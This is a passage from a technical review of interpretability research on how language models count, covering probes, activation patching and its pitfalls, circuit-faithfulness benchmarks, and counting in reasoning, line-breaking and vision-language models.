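Changing the count itself gave mixed results. When Ait Hou and colleagues altered the state so that the probe would read the target count, it had no effect, much as Dai and Fan found with their own readable direction. When they added the difference between the average states for the right and the wrong count, they corrected at most 28 to 43% of the failures. In Gemma-2-27B, this also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample the model had previously got right. These models apparently don't use the probe's direction, but they do use something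 in the average states, which also contain much else.

Steering worked better in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers fitted separate probes for the true count, the model's answer and whether that answer was wrong. They compared the directions for the first two using SVCCA, a method that finds the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of data. The two were largely different, as Garcia's results would suggest. But strengthening the count direction made the models more accurate, while strengthening random directions made them less accurate.

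If that result holds up, it complicates the idea that the count is present but unused. Strengthening a direction would not improve the answer if later layers couldn't read it at all. In those models, the count may influence the answer, but normally too weakly to determine it. The strongest version of the experiment would amplify whatever count the state already contains, because pushing the state towards a number chosen by the experimenter could simply supply the answer.

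Asking a different question can also reveal whether a model uses a quantity. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, models saw Go boards with more stones than the boards in their training data. They could not give the number of stones, but they could still compare the quantities, so they must have used some information about quantity. This doesn't show that they had the exact number, because comparing two boards may require only a rough estimate.

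### Does this contradict the depth account?

Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on single-pass counting to the number of layers. That can't explain most of the failures here, which occur at small counts. The letter counts go up to 3, Garcia's counts to 12, and the probed word lists to 15. Even if counting each item took a new layer, Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers would be enough to reach ten. Llama-3.2-3B changes its answer from 14 to 10 when commas replace spaces, though its number of layers stays the same. A depth limit also wouldn't make a model fail at 11 words and succeed at 12.

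None of this refutes the depth account, because a limit on how far a model can count doesn't guarantee that it counts correctly below the limit. The account is mainly about longer lists. Qwen2.5-7B counts ten repeated words correctly in Venkatesh's test but almost never counts lists of 41 to 50 items correctly in the central study, and these probes don't measure its internal count at such lengths. An experimenter could fit probes there, using words of one and two tokens so that the number of tokens doesn't determine the number of words. If the probes recovered the exact count, the model would be failing to use it, whereas limited depth or precision would be the better explanation if they recovered only a rough count.

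The success of written steps doesn't show which explanation is right either. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models enumerate the items before answering, accuracy rose to 97–100% in the three models they tested. The depth account predicts an improvement because each written number passes through all the layers again. But a model that has trouble turning an internal count into a digit should also improve, since it can copy the last number it wrote.

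A good way to find where the errors arise would be to apply CountScope to the last apple and the last comma of only those partitions in the central study where Qwen2.5-7B wrote a wrong number. If CountScope usually decoded the right count, the errors would arise between the list and the written step, perhaps in head 13 of layer 22 or in the layers after it. If it decoded the same wrong number that the model wrote, the model would have miscounted while reading the list.

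## When can an intervention mislead?

That test would work only if the patch carried the count into the blank prompt and changed nothing else that mattered. Erasures, knockouts and swaps depend on similar assumptions. Researchers have documented several ways these assumptions fail, mostly in tasks other than counting.

### What a blank comma does

Hasani and colleagues set the vectors of commas to zero to test whether commas carry a count. This removes the count, but it also removes the information that the token is a comma, that it belongs to a particular partition, and that another apple follows.

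A zero vector is also unlike anything the network meets in an ordinary run. Before a head or an MLP block reads a vector $z$, many models rescale it with RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues define in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)=\frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G,\qquad \sigma(z)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}z_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $z$ and $G$ is a learned diagonal matrix. Dividing by $\sigma(z)$ gives every ordinary vector the same length before $G$ acts on it, but a zero vector stays zero. (In practice, a tiny constant prevents division by zero.)

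In a head without bias terms, the blank comma then has a key of zero, so its attention score is 0 for every query. The head may still attend to it, because softmax weights depend on relative scores. If ten other tokens each score −2, the blank comma gets a weight of 0.42. Its value is also zero, so the head's output shrinks to 58% of what it would be if the head couldn't read the comma. Qwen2.5 adds learned biases to its keys and values, so a head that reads a blank comma there copies a fixed vector unrelated to the list.

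Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show how misleading zeros can be. They removed a head from the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model in which no other head or MLP block could respond to the change. With zeros in place of the head's output, the right token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been supporting that token. The cause is the final normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are its scaling factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit, then

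$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head supplies 0.2 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.20, so the logit rises by about 0.1 and a helpful head looks harmful. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for another head in the same model, on the tokens where that head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and for 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on other text.

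Random noise can also distort a run. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the output, normally giving it an attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between Mary (0.26) and John (0.21). Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" instead left the heads working as usual, with the names reversed. Restoring the heads that direct these name-copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after the replacement, but only about half of it after the noise.

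The replacement value has also affected results in counting experiments. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B with zeros and, separately, with an average, and the model gave different answers for the same list.

A safer test, which Hasani and colleagues also ran, replaces a comma's vector with one from another comma. The network has produced this replacement vector itself, but the vector carries the other comma's position in the list as well as its count.

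### When later layers make up the loss

Removing a component can also understate its contribution, because later components can compensate for its absence. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They call this the Hydra effect.

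This model had backups even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network does better if other parts can take over.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, including on ordinary text. Perhaps 30% of it came from the normalisation alone. Self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution, so an experimenter can't correct a knockout result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

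*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream in undisturbed runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 (the predecessor of Qwen2.5), their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, whereas unrelated contributions would give a value near 0. Each layer therefore tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer often supplied some of it, mainly early in the network.

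These corrections are most frequent on tokens such as numbers and punctuation marks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a line break was corrected 12.4 times on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". An experimenter who inserts a count at a comma in one layer and lets the run continue may therefore see little change, because the next layer removed part of the insertion. The corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so they may matter less in layer 22 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

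One remedy is to measure the effect of each removal twice, first letting later components respond and then holding them at their values from the undisturbed run. The difference between the two results is the compensation. Hasani and colleagues suggested that other routes partly make up for a blocked head. This comparison would show how much of head 13's contribution later layers replace.

An experimenter should count compensation by other parts of the model when testing whether Qwen2.5-7B needs head 13 to write a partial count, but has to exclude it when measuring what head 13 does in an ordinary run.

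### Different prompts, different heads

Even when the inserted values are realistic, what an experiment can find depends on the prompts. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda knew from earlier work that three heads copy the right name to the output. Patching found at most one of these heads when they altered the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the first two names instead.

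Patching between a counting prompt with partitions of 5, 3 and 6 items and one with partitions of 4, 4 and 6 can reveal components that carry partial counts, but not one that carries only the total, because both prompts total 14.

Very similar inputs can still differ in more than one way. *Counting Circuits* (2026) uses 100 pairs of minimally different dot images to trace how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts. Adding a dot changes the number of dots and, unless the other dots shrink, the total black area. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences for finding components. To confirm an explanation, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the explanation mentions.

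An intervention's apparent effect also depends on how it is measured. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the subject's name with the tokens in the middle of it. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large as in the middle when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. Hasani and colleagues also single out one position, the end of a partition, as holding the count, and part of their evidence is in probabilities. Repeating their erasures with logit differences would show how much the last comma and apple stand out by that measure.

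Patching several layers together can also exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The swap of partial counts covered seven layers, so it is good evidence that those layers together carry the number, but patching any one of them alone might have a much weaker effect.

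### Waking a dormant route

Exchanging whole vectors is crude because they hold much besides the count. Patching only the direction that seems to carry the count is more selective, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how it can produce an illusion.

Suppose that two entries of a vector matter for the experiment. The first follows the count, but no later component reads it. The second would change the answer if it moved, but it is 0 on every ordinary counting prompt. The model doesn't use either to pass on the count. Now the experimenter searches for a direction that changes the answer when patched, and finds $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the two. Patching along $v$ gives

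$$h'=h_{\text{target}}+\big((h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

With a target of $(4,0)$ and a source of $(6,0)$, the patch produces $(5,1)$. The difference in the unused first entry changes the second entry from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. This effect passes through a route that the model never uses for counting, so the patch only seems to have located the count.

A warning sign is that patching only along $v$ changes the answer, even though patching the whole vector gives $(6,0)$ and leaves the answer unchanged. Another check is to remove the part of $v$ that no later component reads. Here that leaves only the second entry, which is the same in both runs, so the effect disappears.

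Makelov and colleagues report real cases of the illusion in the task with John and Mary and in factual recall. They also give an example where patching a subspace works as intended, because earlier analysis had shown where to look.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition is too broad, because it would count some reasonable explanations as illusions. They also attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Their reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that fails the second check, but the case calculated above could still occur. The swap that changed the total from 19 to 21 exchanged whole vectors, so this illusion probably doesn't explain the change. An experiment that swapped only part of each vector would have to rule the illusion out.

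### More than one explanation can pass

An intervention can work as intended and still fail to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits (subsets of a network's components and connections) could reproduce the same behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the tests for alignment with the same network.

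Swapping partial counts can fail to show which algorithm a model uses. A model might add 7, 4 and 8 by first computing 7 + 4 = 11 or by first computing 4 + 8 = 12. Changing the 4 to a 6 gives 21 either way. To distinguish the two algorithms, the experimenter would also have to find and change a state that holds the 11 or the 12.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows researchers to control it. By that standard, the explanation "the model adds its written counts" can be useful before anyone knows the order in which the model adds them. But if two explanations predict different behaviour on new lists, researchers have to test them on those lists.

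A network may also use different circuits for inputs that look like the same task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun ranked more than 79,000 connections by importance, then compared the rankings. Grouping the combinations at a rank correlation threshold of 0.6 produced about five families. Problems with a longer first number formed a different family from those with a longer second number, and in some cases reversing the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, so the circuits probably share a core.

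Hasani and colleagues' tests inside Qwen2.5-7B use only one-digit partial counts. The circuit that adds 7, 4 and 8 might not be the one that adds 17, 24 and 18, even with the same instructions.

### Who chose the variables?

Before running any of these tests, the researcher has to decide what the variables are. She can use causal methods to measure the effect of a "latent count", but not to determine whether that is the right description of what she changed. The same problem arises in epidemiology, where *Does Water Kill?* (Hernán, 2016) argues that a question such as whether obesity causes death has no clear meaning until someone specifies an intervention on obesity.

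The objection applies to counting too, even though everyone agrees how many apples a list has. The number at the last apple of a partition could be the number of items in that partition, the number of items since the last bar, or the apple's position in the latest run of identical words. When all the words in a partition are identical, these three numbers are equal, and a patch that changes one changes all three. A successful patch will then seem to confirm the first interpretation if the researcher hasn't considered the others.

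A researcher also chooses how to map the algorithm's variables to network states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that if she may use any function, she can match any network to any algorithm. Passing the test is then not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Researchers usually allow only simple functions, such as linear ones, and must justify that restriction in some other way.

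The objection doesn't make the experiments arbitrary, because the result can prove the researcher wrong even after she has chosen her variables. For example, the model could have kept its totals of 19 and 14 after the swap. She can also compare rival variables on lists where they differ, as Hasani and colleagues did when they separated an apple's place in its group from the number of apples so far.

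When a text's items are not clearly defined, a researcher should publish the rule for what counts as an item and check a sample by hand. Two people may disagree about how many complaints an e-mail contains, and patching a model's activations can't resolve that disagreement. These precautions also can't protect against a variable that nobody has thought of.

### What a proposed circuit should pass

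Some checks apply to almost any experiment. An experimenter who thinks she has found the attention heads that do the counting should compare them with random heads from the same layers and patch in both directions. She should also test the heads on lists she didn't use to choose them, preferably with new nouns and partition sizes.

A circuit also needs a test as a whole. The usual one is faithfulness, which asks how well the circuit works when everything outside it carries values from another prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

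$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the intact network, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component replaced. If the intact network favours the right count by 6 points, the fully replaced one disfavours it by 2, and the circuit favours it by 4, then $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if removing the same parts from it and from the full network has the same effect on both. It is minimal if each of its parts is needed in at least one such comparison.

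Suppose that head 13 of layer 22 copies a partial count and another head takes over when head 13 is missing. A circuit with head 13 alone could be perfectly faithful. But it isn't complete, because if the experimenter removes head 13 from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit loses the count while the full model still writes it. The whole network is always faithful and complete, but it's useless as an explanation because it leaves nothing out. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers often don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

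A faithfulness of 1 can also arise by accident. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones might match the full network's logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

### How well do the search methods work?

Mueller and colleagues therefore score circuits in two ways. One score rewards methods that find components which improve performance. The other measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from that of the full network:

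$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\left|1-f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the connections. In practice, the benchmark uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The table shows selected results for this second score, where 0 is best. "Names" is the task with John and Mary, and a dash means Mueller and colleagues report no result.

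| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
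| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Information flow routes, which use only recordings of the undisturbed run, usually beat chance but do worse than most methods that compare prompts. Attribution patching with integrated gradients does best on average. It estimates each effect from gradients at several points between the two prompts instead of at just one point.

The estimates often beat the exact patching they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone, which is a poor guide to what happens when many change together. Circuits found by patching in values from another prompt also beat those found by patching in averages, but the benchmark itself scores circuits using values from another prompt, so this comparison isn't neutral.

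A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to implement a known circuit, then measured how often each method ranked a real connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, which is lower than the 0.44 for random ranking.

The benchmark offers limited guidance on counting. Its circuit tests for arithmetic exclude Qwen and Gemma because those models split numbers into digits, which also complicates two-digit totals in Qwen2.5-7B.

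A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find a particular variable inside a vector. The most successful method trains directions to pass interchange interventions. In the best layers, it located the position of the right answer in simple multiple-choice questions with 93 to 96% accuracy. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting vectors into features without such training, did no better than using the vectors' ordinary entries.

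No method convincingly found the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The best accuracy was 66% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the results for Gemma-2-2B were at chance. The models may hold the carry in a form that these methods miss, or they may not add by carrying. A search for the state in which Qwen2.5-7B adds 7 and 4 could fail for either reason, and the experimenter couldn't tell which from the failure alone.

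## Does the explanation hold for reasoning models and other tasks?

In the partition experiments, Qwen2.5-7B counts repeated nouns and writes out steps because the prompt prescribes them. Many newer models write out their reasoning without a prescribed format, and real texts seldom have bars between the items to count. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models count items scattered through long texts, using models that can either reason first or answer directly.

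### Counting records in a long text

Shan and colleagues inserted records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into essays by Paul Graham and asked the model to count them. With reasoning off, the model writes only a total, but with reasoning on, it usually lists the records it finds first.

The study tested twelve models or pairs of models on 1 to 20 records in texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. With reasoning off, median accuracy in the shortest texts fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy in all twelve cases, by 28 to 63 percentage points.

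Dai and Fan, by contrast, found a median change of zero when they switched on reasoning for rows of identical symbols. The results probably differ because each record names a different city, so a written list shows which records the model has already counted. If so, the city names serve as landmarks, as the bars and labels do for apples.

Listing can also fail, because one missed or repeated record makes the total wrong. If each of $N$ steps fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the accuracy is $(1-\gamma)^N$. A failure rate of 2% gives 90% accuracy for five records but only 67% for twenty. A version of this formula with a separate failure rate for each text length fits the median accuracies well, even for counts left out of the fitting ($R^2$ of 0.92). Reasoning can reduce accuracy in very long texts. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 trials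 without reasoning. With reasoning, it was right in only 14 of 30, mostly because it reached the output limit before giving an answer.

### All the records at once, or one at a time

For their internal analysis, Shan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on texts of about 10,000 tokens, and defined a score for each of two attention patterns. The broad retrieval score applies when reasoning is off. Let $M_h$ be the total attention that head $h$ gives to the records from the token just before the answer, and $p_{hj}$ the share of it that goes to record $j$. Then

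$$B_h=\frac{M_h\,e^{H_h}}{N},\qquad H_h=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{hj}\log p_{hj}$$

The factor $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records that the head attends to. For example, a head that gives a total of 0.6 of its attention to ten records scores 0.6 if it spreads that attention evenly, but 0.06 if all of it goes to one record.

The targeted retrieval score applies while the model writes its list. It is the attention that a head gives to the next record:

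$$T_h(q_k,S_k)=\sum_{s\in S_k}A_h(q_k,s)$$

Here $q_k$ is the token from which the model looks up item $k$, $S_k$ is the set of tokens in the matching record, and $A_h$ is the attention weight.

With reasoning off, the 32 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B each effectively covered 81% of the records on average. With reasoning on, heads focused on one record at a time. In one example, about 90% of the attention that a head in layer 25 gave to records went to the next record at each of three successive steps.

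Shan and colleagues also tested how clearly the model's vectors distinguish one count from the next. They averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 10 and assigned each new vector to the nearest average, a task where guessing would be right 10% of the time. With reasoning off, they used the last token of each record and classified 46% of the vectors in Qwen3-8B correctly. With reasoning on, they used the last token of each item in the written list and classified 98% correctly.

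That contrast is overstated. It comes from 30 texts with exactly ten records, which the researchers chose because the model had written a correct list numbered from 1 to 10. The printed numbers could make the vectors easy to tell apart. The table gives their results on new texts not selected this way.

| What the classifier reads | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, count so far | 46% | 59% |
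| Gemma-4-E4B, count so far | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, total just before the answer | 67% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, total just before the answer | 58% | 70% |

Reasoning still helps in every row, but in Qwen3-8B the gain is much larger at the answer than during the list. With reasoning on, the total also depends less on what the model counts. A classifier fitted on cities lost 17 points in Qwen3-8B and 15 in Gemma-4-E4B when tested on flowers with reasoning off, but 2 and 0 points with reasoning on.

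Well-separated counts may not be essential, though. Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to count three chosen characters in shuffled passages of Shakespeare. The one that answered directly reached 21% accuracy, and the one that first listed the characters reached 95%. The two attention patterns appeared here as well. But in the listing model, the classifier got the count so far right only 15 to 34% of the time, depending on the layer. (They trained only one network of each kind.)

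### A readable count that doesn't steer

With reasoning off, a ridge probe could predict the running count of records from the vectors at the end of each record, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Shan and colleagues then tried to change the answer by shifting the vectors of the last record along such a probe's direction. They used ten texts per model, each with three records that the model had counted correctly.

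Pushing the models towards a higher count didn't work. Gemma-4-E4B never changed its answer. Qwen3-8B's answer changed seven times, all when the push was applied at layers 19 and 21, and six of those changes were from 3 down to 2. Pushing along random directions also lowered answers. Dai and Fan had a similar failure with their own readable direction.

The test was small, and the researchers had fitted the direction on texts with ten records rather than three. If the counts lie along a curve, the direction that best separates 1 from 10 may not point from 3 to 4.

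Another of their experiments points to a more basic reason. They replaced the records with ordinary text and then restored the original vectors. Restoring every token of the records in the first layer reduced the error by about half the true count. Restoring only the last token of each record, where the probe reads its number, changed the error by no more than 1.5 percentage points. So a probe can easily read the number at the end of a record even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

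This differs from the lists of apples, where Hasani and colleagues could change the answer by replacing the last item. In a long text without reasoning, the model seems to gather information from all the records when it answers, as its attention pattern would suggest. In support of this, removing the broad retrieval heads shifted Gemma-4-E4B's answer by 24.7% of the true count, compared with 6.0% for removing random heads. The effect in Qwen3-8B was larger.

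The models can't easily use the number to find a record by its position either. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B gave the right record only 13% of the time when asked for one by position, such as the sixth of ten. That is hardly better than picking at random. With reasoning on, it was right 98% of the time.

### Keeping the place in a list

Shan and colleagues tested the targeted heads by switching them off while each model wrote its list, using texts that had not been used to choose the heads. Switching off 128 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads raised its rate of failing to write the correct next item by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads from the same layers. Switching off six heads in Gemma-4-E4B raised the failure rate by 80 points, compared with 6.7 for random ones. These figures come from only ten trials per model.

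The number of heads matters for the partition study. Qwen3-8B still found the next record in at least nine of ten trials with up to 64 heads removed, so blocking heads one at a time would probably have shown no effect. After small groups were removed, some later heads paid more attention to the records. This makes it more credible that parallel routes hide the effect of single heads in Qwen2.5-7B, as Hasani and colleagues proposed. But in Gemma-4-E4B, removing one head in layer 30 reduced correct next items to one in ten.

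In unnumbered lists, copying a later item's vectors into the item before it usually made the models skip ahead (in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 with Gemma-4-E4B), while inserting the earlier item's own vectors rarely did. The researchers removed some filler text to put both items at the same token position, which rules out distance from the start as the cue.

Copying an earlier item's vectors into a later item made Qwen3-8B repeat a record in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 22 of 30. After the repeat, Gemma-4-E4B usually continued in order from that record (18 of 22 trials), but Qwen3-8B rarely did (5 of 29).

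Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied vectors encode the record's content as well as the model's progress. The content may matter a lot, because copying the whole item, including the city's name, worked better than copying only its end. Qwen3-8B also performed poorly when asked for the sixth record, which suggests that a number alone does little to help the model find the next record.

An experimenter could test whether the model follows a counter or the city's name by using texts that list the same city at different positions. Suppose Lima is sixth in the source text and third in the target text, and the experimenter copies the vectors of the source's sixth item into the target's list. The model should next write the target's seventh record if it follows a counter, or the fourth if it follows the name.

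The models need their written reasoning to produce the final total, but not the original records. Erasing the reasoning cut accuracy from 97% to 1% in Qwen3-8B and from 70% to 15% in Gemma-4-E4B, while erasing the records had no effect. But erasing the reasoning removes everything in it, including any printed numbers, so these figures don't show which parts of it the models use.

In an experiment with unnumbered bullet points, the built-in reasoning was off and the prompt told the models to list the records and then give the total. Erasing the list reduced accuracy from 100% to 12% in Qwen3-8B and from 79% to 30% in Gemma-4-E4B, although the list contained no item numbers to copy. Erasing the original records now reduced accuracy too, but only to 91% and 62%. The models still had to count the bullet points without further steps, but they could count from a short list instead of searching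 through 10,000 tokens. That list is much closer to the lists of up to nine items that Hasani and colleagues used in 2025.

### How this compares with counting partitions

In both tasks, the model breaks a long count into smaller operations, writes down their results and bases its final answer mainly on what it has written, but the operations differ between the tasks.

| | Partitioned lists | Scattered records |
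|---|---|---|
| What one written step covers | A group of items | One record |
| What marks the steps | Bars and labels in the prompt | The model's own list |
| How the model gets the total | Adds the partial counts | Reads or counts its list |
| Evidence that the total depends on the steps | Swapping a partial count moves the total towards the new sum | Erasing the reasoning ruins the total |
| Evidence that the input no longer matters | Weak attention to the list | Erasing the records changes nothing with reasoning on |
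| Controls | No control swaps reported | Random heads, the item's own vectors, new texts |

The study of scattered records can't confirm the partition account's claim that the model counts a group internally before it writes a number, because each step has only one record and so there is no group to count. The study also doesn't test the addition. It does support the claim that written steps replace the original input as the source of the total, and it is better evidence for this than attention maps are.

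Shan and colleagues give the stronger evidence, because they report how often each intervention worked and compare it with suitable controls. But Hasani and colleagues test a more specific prediction by swapping partial counts, which should produce a particular new total, such as 21 instead of 19. Erasing the reasoning shows only that the model needs something in it. A similar test for scattered records would erase one item from an unnumbered list and check whether the total falls by exactly one.

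### Characters in a line

Text with a fixed line width gives a model a reason to count even without instructions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one example, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word fits if it is "tin", which brings the line to 46, but not if it is "aluminum", which brings it to 51.

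After the first layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. With counts up to 150, that still allows an error of several characters, and a separate set of probes had a typical error of five. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. They argue that a single dimension could not keep 150 counts distinct enough and that a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful.

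They tested the curve by erasing the subspace that contains it. This did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break, unlike erasing a random subspace of the same size. In a second test, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

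So a latent count can control behaviour when the experimenter moves it along the curve. That may be one reason pushing Qwen3-8B along a straight line failed, although nobody has tried following the curve on the scattered records.

Certain attention heads detect the end of the line by comparing the current count with the line width. Each responds most strongly when the two differ by a particular amount. This amount differs between heads, so several heads together can estimate the remaining space. Many heads also help build the count, since no single head produces enough variation to form the whole curve. Partition counting may be less distributed, but searching for a single counting head would be the wrong approach to line breaks.

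### Dots in a picture

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced how counts pass through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with the same number of attention heads (784) as Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced vectors from one picture with vectors from a picture with a different number of dots, then checked whether the model's answer switched to that number. Before layer 15, replacing the vectors of the image tokens usually switched the answer. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply and the last prompt token became more important, peaking at layer 23.

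The count thus seems to move from the image to the answer position in layers 15 to 22. In Qwen2.5-7B, the head that matters most for copying partial counts is in layer 22, so the transfer happens at a similar depth in both models. This similarity is suggestive, but the experiments differ too much to show that the same heads transfer the count in both.

Che and colleagues also patched heads one at a time and found 43 whose effect on the logit difference exceeded their threshold. They sorted these by what each head attends to and which words its output favours, which gave four kinds, from early heads that extract colour and shape to late ones that help produce the number.

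They are sceptical of probes in this setting. On simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything, just as a probe on a plain list can succeed by reading token position. They direct this criticism partly at CountScope, but it applies less well there because CountScope trains no classifier.

### Does the answer exist before the steps?

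A model could work out its total while reading the list and then write steps that merely lead up to it. Arithmetic problems make this easier to test, because the experimenter can choose every intermediate value. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" The models restated the equations, then wrote B=5 and finally A=6.

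Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, probes recovered the intermediate value (5 for "B=2+3") in 50.5% of cases and the answer in 17.9%. While it wrote the steps, they reached 100% and 97.4%. The other eight models showed the same pattern. Kudo and colleagues also patched in vectors from other problems. Patching at "B=2+3" in the question hardly affected the value that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for B, but patching at the restated equation did. They concluded that the models compute their answers as they write.

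A simpler experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points the same way. Researchers stopped Qwen2.5-3B after each step of 200 school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full reasoning. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step. This shows when the model can state the answer, though it might hold some information about it earlier.

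Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, challenges the use of probes here. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary probe at the end of a word problem read a digit from the question only 13 to 27% of the time, depending on the layer. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit identified it 85% of the time on average. So a probe can fail to read a value that is present. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because it might combine traces of the 2 and the 3 that the model itself has never added.

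Patching has the same ambiguity. In a shorter version of the task that Kudo and colleagues used, Merin replaced the whole vector at the end of B's equation with the one from another problem, and the model wrote that problem's value for B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part that encodes the copied digit had the same effect. Replacing the part that encodes the sum, after removing any overlap with the copy, produced the other problem's value in only 2% of pairs. The patch had moved a digit used to compute the sum, with little sign that it had moved the sum itself.

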